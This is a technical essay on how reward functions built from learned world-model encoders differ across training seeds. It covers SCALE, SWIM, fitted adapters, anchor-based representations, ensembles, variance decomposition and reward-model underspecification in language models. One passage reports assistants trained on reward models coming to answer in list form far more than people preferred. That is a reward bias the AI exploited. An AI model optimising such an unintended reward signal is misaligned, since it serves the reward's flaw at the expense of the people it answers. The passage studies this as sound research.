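The next table shows how far SCALE gets. The last two columns are calculated, assuming that every retrained encoder reaches the reported rank correlation.

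| Task | Correlation with state distance, LeWorldModel | With SCALE | Minimum agreement between two SCALE encoders | Agreement if deviations are unrelated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Push-T | 0.13 | 0.77 | 0.19 | 0.59 |
| Reacher | 0.18 | 0.53 | below 0 | 0.28 |
| Cube | 0.00 | 0.56 | below 0 | 0.31 |
| TwoRoom | 0.41 | 0.77 | 0.19 | 0.59 |
| PointMaze | 0.52 | 0.80 | 0.28 | 0.64 |

The constraint has to act on distance itself. A control experiment replaced it with a small network trained to recover the state q from the latent. The state became easy to recover, but the correlation on Push-T rose only to 0.18.

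SCALE improved average success on all five tasks with both planners tested, by 0.3 to 11.7 points. The results pool two training runs, each tested on six sets of episodes, so the published spread combines variation from retraining with chance differences between test sets. The paper doesn't report how well the two encoders agree.

*SWIM* (Hu, Bo and colleagues, 2026) provides a better test of retraining, with five training seeds per method. It also replaces SCALE's equal weights with learned ones. To learn them, it multiplies the later change in each state variable by a weight between 0 and 1, and trains a network to predict the robot's recorded action from the current state and these weighted changes. A penalty shrinks weights that don't help the prediction. The target distance is then Σ g_k(q_{i,k} − q_{j,k})², where g_k is the weight of variable k. SWIM has two versions, which use different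 losses to learn the weights.

| Task | LeWorldModel | SCALE, equal weights | SWIM, hinge loss | SWIM, InfoNCE loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cube | 67.7 ± 1.0 | 74.6 ± 1.1 | 75.9 ± 1.5 | 75.8 ± 1.2 |
| Two cubes | 16.4 ± 1.1 | 18.2 ± 0.8 | 19.4 ± 1.1 | 19.3 ± 0.7 |
| Three cubes | 30.6 ± 0.8 | 31.3 ± 1.2 | 32.6 ± 1.0 | 32.4 ± 0.5 |
| Four cubes | 28.3 ± 1.0 | 29.6 ± 0.7 | 30.7 ± 0.9 | 30.5 ± 0.6 |
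| Scene (drawer, window, buttons) | 30.5 ± 0.5 | 33.4 ± 1.9 | 37.3 ± 3.3 | 39.4 ± 2.3 |

SCALE has a higher success rate than LeWorldModel on every task, but its results don't consistently vary less across training seeds. Its standard deviation is smaller on two tasks and larger on three. On Scene, where success improves most, the standard deviation grows from 0.5 to as much as 3.3 percentage points.

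Most of these differences are too small to interpret. Each trained model runs 600 episodes, and the success rate over 600 independent attempts with a 30% chance of success has a standard deviation of 1.9 points. The encoders could agree much more or much less than before without noticeably changing the table. The SWIM columns also use the best penalty for each task and a single fixed seed for learning the weights, so they leave out any variation due to that seed.

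SCALE lets the designer choose the variables, although the data still influence their scale. SWIM learns its weights from recorded behaviour, and they can be surprising. For the single cube, at one penalty setting, only five of 22 weights reached 0.5: those for the heights of the gripper and the cube, and for three measures of the arm's joint angles. The cube's horizontal position wasn't among them, though a user who photographs a cube in a new place probably cares about it most. Under the weakest penalty, one of the cube's two horizontal coordinates had the highest weight, so the designer's choice of penalty also affects what counts as near.

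### Fitting a cost to a frozen encoder

Freezing a pretrained encoder gives perfect agreement between runs, but the distances are whatever pretraining produced. Designers can correct them with a small trained network, which may bring back some of the disagreement.

*Learning Latent Goal Costs for Visual World-Model Planning with an Expanding Curriculum*, by Mylonas and Spyropoulos, trains a correcting network, or adapter, for tasks in which a ball has to pass through a doorway or around an obstacle. The adapter transforms the latents of both the predicted state and the goal before the planner compares them. At first it changes nothing, so the first plans use ordinary latent distance. The planner practises from positions close to the goal, where that distance works well. The adapter then learns to give later frames of successful attempts a lower cost than earlier ones, and practice moves to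 starting positions farther away.

Success rose from 54% to 98% in the doorway task and from 82% to 96% in the maze, over 50 matched cases each. Mylonas and Spyropoulos also moved the wall and the doorway to positions that were not in the adapter's training data. For pairs of ball positions, they checked whether the one with the shorter legal route to the goal had the lower cost. The adapted cost ordered 85.8% of pairs correctly, compared with 71.9% for the original distance.

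They didn't measure how much rankings vary between retrained adapters. Two adapters that each order 85.8% of pairs correctly could disagree on up to 28.4% of pairs if their errors fell on different pairs. The uncorrected distance is less accurate, but for a fixed encoder it always gives the same ranking because it has no adapter to retrain. A fitted cost can therefore bring rankings closer to the intended one while making them less repeatable.

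*Time-to-Goal* also freezes the encoder and learns from time order, but it needs no success signal. It takes three frames from a recording and trains a small network to place the first frame closer to the second than to the third. Average success over four tasks rose from 32.7% to 63.0%. The standard errors over three seeds fell on three tasks and rose on Push-T, from 2.3 to 5.9 points. Unless each seed had its own encoder, these errors don't measure the effect of retraining the encoder.

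Both methods get their constraint from the environment and the collected trajectories. Mylonas and Spyropoulos's method also requires someone to define success, and its adapter extends that definition to states that fall short of success.

### Describing states by their similarity to anchors

Moschella, Maiorca and colleagues (2022), in *Relative representations enable zero-shot latent space communication*, leave the encoder's training alone and change how its output is written down. The designer picks a fixed set of example inputs, called anchors, and replaces each latent with its cosine similarities to them:

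r(s) = (cos(φ(s), φ(a₁)), …, cos(φ(s), φ(a_k))).

Rotating, reflecting or rescaling the latent space doesn't change r(s), and neither does a shift if the designer centres the latents first.

These changes do not alter a Euclidean goal ranking either, so the method removes only differences that could not affect that ranking and leaves those that could. For example, suppose the goal has latent (1, 1), two states have latents (2, 1) and (1, 3), and one anchor lies along each axis. The relative representation places the first state at distance 0.32 from the goal and the second at 0.46. If a retrained encoder doubles the second coordinate of every latent, the distances become 0.32 and 0.30, so the second state is now closer to the goal.

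Relative representations are more useful for swapping encoders and for keeping a fixed success threshold. They help with the threshold because they remove the encoder's unit of length. Moschella and colleagues joined one network's encoder to another's decoder without further training, and *The Geometry of Meaning in Neural Manifolds* (2026) describes the same approach across seeds and architectures. A policy that reads relative representations might keep working after its encoder is replaced, even if the new encoder's reward differs.

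Evidence that retrained encoders differ only in these harmless ways is weak. Moschella and colleagues repeatedly trained an autoencoder with a two-dimensional latent on handwritten digits and found that distances were approximately the same in every run. *Latent Communication in Artificial Neural Networks* (2024) extends the comparison to larger latents by plotting each run's principal components, and the plots look alike. But these plots show only the directions in which the latents vary most, and the arm-and-cube encoders would look alike there too. Syrota and colleagues measured distances in 30 retrained models and found that the distances varied from model to model.

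Moschella and colleagues compared two word-embedding models on about 20,000 words, using 300 anchors. The Jaccard overlap of each word's ten nearest neighbours was 0.34 in one direction and 0.39 in the other, so the models shared five or six of the ten. The models were trained on different data, which probably explains part of the disagreement.

The designer supplies the anchors, and they also affect the goal ranking. If the rows of a matrix A are the anchors' latents and u is the state's latent, all scaled to length 1, then r(s) = Au. The squared distance between this state and another with scaled latent v is (u − v)ᵀAᵀA(u − v), so differences count for more in the directions the anchors cover most heavily. For example, adding anchors along the hand's direction would increase the weight of hand errors.

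### Averaging the rewards of several encoders

An ensemble of encoders needs no new information. The designer trains K encoders, divides each encoder's reward by that reward's standard deviation over a common set of states, and gives the agent the average of the results. Without the division, the encoder with the largest latents would dominate the average.

If every pair of encoders has reward correlation ρ, two separate ensembles of K encoders have a correlation of

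Kρ / (1 + (K − 1)ρ).

If each encoder's reward has correlation m with the reward the designer intended, the ensemble's correlation with it is

m / √(ρ + (1 − ρ)/K).

The next table gives results calculated for a hypothetical case with ρ = 0.5 and m = 0.4, because none of the teams above tested an ensemble.

| Encoders in each ensemble | Agreement between two ensembles | Correlation with the intended reward |
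|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.40 |
| 5 | 0.83 | 0.52 |
| 10 | 0.91 | 0.54 |
| 50 | 0.98 | 0.56 |

Averaging an ensemble of encoders brings agreement close to 1, but the correlation with the intended reward never exceeds 0.57, because averaging removes the disagreement between members and leaves the errors they share. If all the encoders omit the cube, the ensemble's reward ignores it too. If half record the cube and half the lighting, the ensemble's reward depends on both. In that case, among states where the arm is already in place, the ensemble's squared-distance reward has a correlation of only about 0.71 with one based on the cube alone.

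Averaging distances across encoders helps against false goals that only one encoder has. Suppose one of ten encoders, with rewards on the same scale, places a wrong state at distance 0 from the goal while the others place it at 5. The average distance is 4.5, so the agent has little reason to stop there. Taking the largest of the ten distances would be stricter, but each state's reward would then depend only on the encoder that places it farthest from the goal. Neither rule helps when every encoder makes the same mistake. For example, encoders that take a single frame as input give an object passing through the goal position the same latent as one at rest there.

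## How much of the goal the learning algorithm supplies

Suppose a designer fixes the training images, loss, architecture, distance formula and goal photograph, then trains the encoder twice with different seeds. If state a is nearer to the goal in one run and state b is nearer in the other, the designer's choices don't determine which state is nearer. They allow a range of possible rewards, and the seed determines which one results.

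This argument covers only the part of the ranking that changes between runs. Where two runs agree, the order may come either from the designer's specification or from a tendency of the training process that no one chose. To estimate how much of the goal the learning algorithm supplies, a researcher has to measure how much the rewards differ after retraining and find out why they agree elsewhere.

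### The run-specific share

Take K retrained encoders and one goal image. Compute each encoder's reward on the same set of states, subtract its mean and divide by its standard deviation. Each standardized reward R_i then has mean 0 and variance 1 over the states. At a single state s, the variance of the K rewards is

V(s) = 1/(K(K − 1)) · Σ_{i<j} (R_i(s) − R_j(s))².

For one pair of encoders, the average of (R_i(s) − R_j(s))² over the states is 1 + 1 − 2ρ_ij, where ρ_ij is the correlation between their rewards. With K(K − 1)/2 pairs, the average of V(s) over the states is

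2/(K(K − 1)) · Σ_{i<j} (1 − ρ_ij) = 1 − ρ̄,

where ρ̄ is the mean pairwise correlation. This is the run-specific share. The squared Pearson distance used in EPIC is (1 − ρ_ij)/2, so its mean over pairs is half the share.

If ρ̄ is 0.8, the share is 0.2, the mean squared distance is 0.1, and the root-mean-square distance is 0.32. The table gives other values. Its last column assumes that the rewards are jointly Gaussian and that every pair of encoders has the same correlation.

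| Mean correlation ρ̄ | Run-specific share | Root-mean-square distance | Pairs of states that two encoders rank in opposite orders |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.07 | 5% |
| 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.16 | 10% |
| 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.32 | 20% |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 33% |
| 0 | 1 | 0.71 | 50% |

Even when the share is 0.01, about one in 22 pairs of states reverses order. Most of these reversals involve states at nearly equal distances from the goal.

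The mean can hide a single outlying run. The share is 0.2 when ten encoders all correlate with one another at 0.8. It is also 0.2 when nine are identical and the tenth is unrelated to them, because 36 of the 45 pairs then correlate perfectly and the other 9 don't correlate at all. A designer who trains only one encoder can expect a goal moderately different from what another run would give in the first case, but has a one-in-ten chance of an unrelated goal in the second.

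### Varying latent size and normalization too

The same calculation can divide the variance among several choices. Suppose a team trains 30 encoders, using two normalizations, three latent sizes and five seeds for each combination. It then averages the correlations separately for pairs of encoders that differ in one, two or three respects. The correlations here are invented.

| What differs between the two encoders | Pairs | Mean correlation |
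|---|---|---|
| Seed | 60 | 0.80 |
| Seed and latent size | 150 | 0.65 |
| Seed, latent size and normalization | 150 | 0.50 |

The seed accounts for 1 − 0.80 = 0.20 of the variance, latent size for 0.80 − 0.65 = 0.15, and normalization for 0.65 − 0.50 = 0.15. The remaining 0.50 is common to all the encoders. The team could use another 75 pairs, which differ in seed and normalization but not in latent size, to check whether latent size has the same effect under both normalizations. With only two normalizations, the 0.15 for normalization would be a very rough estimate.

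### A variance analysis of 12,000 encoders

No published study appears to have applied this design to goal rewards. The nearest precedent is a study of disentanglement, the property that each number in a latent tracks one feature of the scene, such as an object's colour or position. Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2019), in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, trained more than 12,000 variational autoencoders on seven image data sets. They used six training objectives, each at six regularization strengths, with 50 seeds per combination. All the models had the same architecture and a latent size of ten.

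They rated every encoder on six disentanglement scores and used regression to see how well the designer's choices predicted the scores. The objective alone explained 37% of the variance on average, and the objective and regularization strength together explained 59%. They attributed the remaining 41% to the seed. Each data set's row in the table averages its six scores.

| Data set | Objective | Added by regularization strength | Seed |
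|---|---|---|---|
| Noisy-dSprites (simple shapes on a noisy background) | 19% | 13% | 68% |
| Shapes3D (coloured shapes in a room) | 20% | 36% | 44% |
| SmallNORB (photographs of toys) | 65% | 18% | 17% |
| All seven data sets | 37% | 22% | 41% |

For individual scores, the objective's share ranged from 1% to 89%. *A Sober Look at the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020), the team's expanded study of over 14,000 models, reports the same overall figures of 37% and 59%.

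These scores give each encoder one number for quality and don't measure goal rankings. Doubling one axis of a perfectly disentangled latent leaves it disentangled but can rank b ahead of a. Rotating the latent by 45 degrees mixes the features but leaves every Euclidean distance the same. The seed's effect on goal rankings could therefore be much larger or smaller than 41%.

Existing encoders could help settle this. Locatello and colleagues released more than 10,000 encoders from the same family as Nair and colleagues' goal encoder. Fifty seeds give 1,225 pairs of encoders for a single setting, so a researcher could calculate run-specific shares without training anything.

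### Language reward models

Machine-learning researchers call a training procedure underspecified if it reliably produces models that do well on held-out data from the training distribution but behave differently from one another on other data. *Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues, 2023) takes the term from D'Amour and colleagues and applies it to reward models for language, which learn to score replies from people's choices between pairs of replies.

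Researchers pretrained five copies of the language model T5 from scratch at each of three sizes, then fine-tuned each copy five times, which gave 25 reward models per task and size. The 25 models in each set were about equally accurate on held-out data. For the largest size on a summarization task, accuracy averaged 71.4%, with a standard deviation of 0.8 points.

The reward models disagreed much more when picking the best of many replies. Two models from different pretraining runs ranked different replies highest out of 16 more than half the time, at every model size, for both summaries and assistant dialogue. Models from the same pretraining run agreed more often. Each pretraining seed also selected a different sample of text, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the initial weights, but nobody chose the weights or the sample with the reward in mind.

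This is stronger evidence than the disentanglement scores because it concerns rewards. These reward models were also trained with labels that directly compared the outcomes they would score. A typical goal encoder has no such labels, so goal encoders might vary more, but a single robot scene has far fewer features on which they could differ than English text does.

### Agreement that no one chose

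A low run-specific share doesn't show that the designer determined the goal, because all the runs can share a bias. In Eisenstein and colleagues' dialogue data, about 8% of both the replies people preferred and the replies they rejected were in list form. Yet when the team trained an assistant on each of five reward models with different pretraining seeds, three of the assistants came to give roughly half their answers as lists. An assistant trained on the average of the five rewards showed a similar increase.

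Goal encoders trained from different seeds can also all fail. Strohm, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping JEPA World Models Plannable When Little of the Frame Moves*, trained LeWorldModel on a simulated task in which a small disc must reach a coloured zone or push one of several small objects into it. A similar model solves Push-T 98% of the time. On the disc task, models trained from three seeds succeeded in 0, 2 and 1 of 400 trials each. One run diverged near the end of training, so the team tested an earlier checkpoint from it.

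They trace the failure to how little of the image moves. Under random actions, the disc seldom hits an object, so only 0.37% of the frame changes in each model step, compared with 0.64% on Push-T. An encoder can ignore the disc and the objects and still predict the next latent well. Attempts to recover the disc's position from the latent did no better than always guessing the average position. The planning cost also barely varied, with a standard deviation of 0.1% of its mean over 1,000 random action sequences. Making the objects lighter and the disc larger and faster raised success to as much as 53%, with the same loss.

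The designers chose the loss and the scene, but they did not choose to leave the objects out of the goal. These tests do not show how large the run-specific share is. It would be low if the three encoders all record the same background features, and high if their distances vary so little that standardizing them mostly magnifies noise. In either case, the planner has no usable goal.

A researcher needs the designer's intended reward to separate shared bias from intended content. A simulator can compute this reward if the designer states how to weight each error. If every run's reward has correlation m with the intended reward, the variance divides into three parts.

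| Part of the variance | Formula | Example with ρ̄ = 0.8 and m = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Matches the intended reward | m² | 0.36 |
| Shared by all runs but not intended | ρ̄ − m² | 0.44 |
| Run-specific | 1 − ρ̄ | 0.20 |

In this example, retraining would reveal less than a third of the variance that the designer didn't intend. The run-specific share is therefore best read as a lower bound on how much the designer left unspecified on the tested states.

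### Would larger encoders agree?

If the Platonic Representation Hypothesis is right and networks become more alike as they grow, run-specific shares should shrink with size, but the evidence for the hypothesis is disputed. After correcting for chance, Gröger and colleagues found support only for a weaker claim about neighbours, which they call the Aristotelian Representation Hypothesis. They found the same pattern between video and language models.

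If large encoders agree on which states are neighbours but not on the distances between them, sparse and dense rewards should behave differently. A sparse reward that accepts the ten states nearest to the goal depends only on which states are neighbours, so the encoders could agree on it. Their dense rewards could still disagree because those also depend on the distances.

Part of the dispute concerns the choice of layer. Studies of convergence often compare every layer of one network with every layer of another and keep the highest score, which rises by chance as networks get deeper. Gröger and colleagues correct for this, but Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, argue that correcting the highest score across layers can itself remove the trend, so convergence in overall geometry remains an open question. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?*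 (2026) adds that the global and neighbour measures differ in what they compare as well as in scale, so the contrast between them is hard to interpret. A study of goal rewards can avoid the layer problem because the reward always uses the same layer.

Even real convergence wouldn't show that the designer or the world had determined the goal. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026), a study of language models, finds that models with random, untrained weights resemble each other more than trained models do, and attributes much of the similarity to their shared architecture. Untrained encoders would be a useful control for goal rewards too. If their rewards already have a mean correlation of 0.7 and training raises it to 0.8, most of the agreement may come from the architecture.

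*The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) raises the philosophical objection that, without a criterion for what a representation is about, researchers can mistake a spurious correlation for a shared picture of reality. Suppose a lamp is on in every training image where the cube is in place. Ten encoders could agree perfectly on a latent coordinate that responds to both, but this wouldn't show whether the goal concerns the cube or the lamp. Images with the cube in place and the lamp off would show how the reward responds to each.

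### Choices made without the goal in mind

A designer who sets the latent size to 192 has made a choice, even without thinking about its effect on the goal. Differences in the goal between seeds are therefore stronger evidence that the learning algorithm determined it than differences between latent sizes or normalizations. The nested design separates these sources of variation, and only the variation between seeds occurs with everything the designer specified held fixed.

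Setting the random seed to 0 in the program makes the encoder nearly repeatable, and the full program then determines the goal ranking. The designer chose that seed without knowing which ranking it would produce, and would have accepted seed 1 just as readily. The designer is still responsible for using the result, much as someone who lets a coin decide is responsible for acting on it.

To judge whether a designer used a value to specify the goal, it is more useful to ask whether they would have changed it on seeing the ranking than whether they set it. A designer who trains ten encoders from different seeds and keeps the one that best matches labelled comparisons between near misses has used the seed to specify the goal. A designer who keeps the run with the lowest training loss probably hasn't. Locatello and colleagues found no training-time score, such as reconstruction error, that reliably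 picked out the more disentangled encoders. When they used labels to choose settings, models trained with those settings matched or beat a randomly chosen model 80.7% of the time when judged by the same score on the same data set, but only 59.3% of the time on a different data set.

This objection therefore limits what a researcher can conclude from variation across hyperparameters. It is weaker for variation across seeds, unless the designer chose among the runs by looking at their goals.

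### Variation that never affects behaviour

Rewards can differ between runs without changing what an agent does. The usual loss for language reward models depends only on the difference between the scores of two replies to the same prompt. Adding any constant to all of a model's scores for that prompt therefore doesn't change which reply wins. Eisenstein and colleagues added a small penalty to the loss to keep this constant from being arbitrary, because arbitrary constants would have distorted their ensembles.

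In *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* (2025), ten reward models share a frozen language model and the same preference data, and differ only in a small final layer. Their scores vary from model to model, and so does the gap between the scores of the preferred and rejected replies. Adding a constant to all of a model's scores doesn't change that gap, so constant offsets can't explain all of the disagreement.

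For latent distance, standardizing removes constants and differences of scale, but not disagreement about lighting that the robot can't change or about the order of states that it can't reach. The run-specific share can therefore overstate how much behaviour would change after retraining. It can also understate the change, as with the arm-and-cube encoders, whose share is only 0.002 over all states although only one of them records the cube. Cross-encoder regret and success rates can show whether a given share matters in practice.

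### Dependence on the states and settings

The share also depends on which states the researcher samples. For the arm-and-cube pair, it rises from almost 0 to 1 as the variation in the arm's position falls to zero. Eisenstein and colleagues saw a similar effect with real reward models. Agreement between the reward models fell as the team trained a language model on one of them, especially when they let the language model move far from its starting behaviour.

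The share of the goal that the learning algorithm supplies depends on the kind of state. No single share describes an encoder for every purpose, so a report should give a separate share for each kind of state.

A factor's share of the variance can also depend on the range of settings tested. Locatello and colleagues' percentages are shares of the total variance across the models they trained. If a wider range of regularization strengths had doubled the variance due to strength, the seed's share would have fallen from 41% to about 34%, even though the seed's effect had not changed. The nested design avoids this problem for the seed because it standardizes each reward separately and compares seeds only within one setting. The shares for latent size and normalization still depend on which values the team tries. Latent size would probably get a small share if the team compared latents with 184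 and 192 numbers, but could get a large one if it compared 2 and 192.
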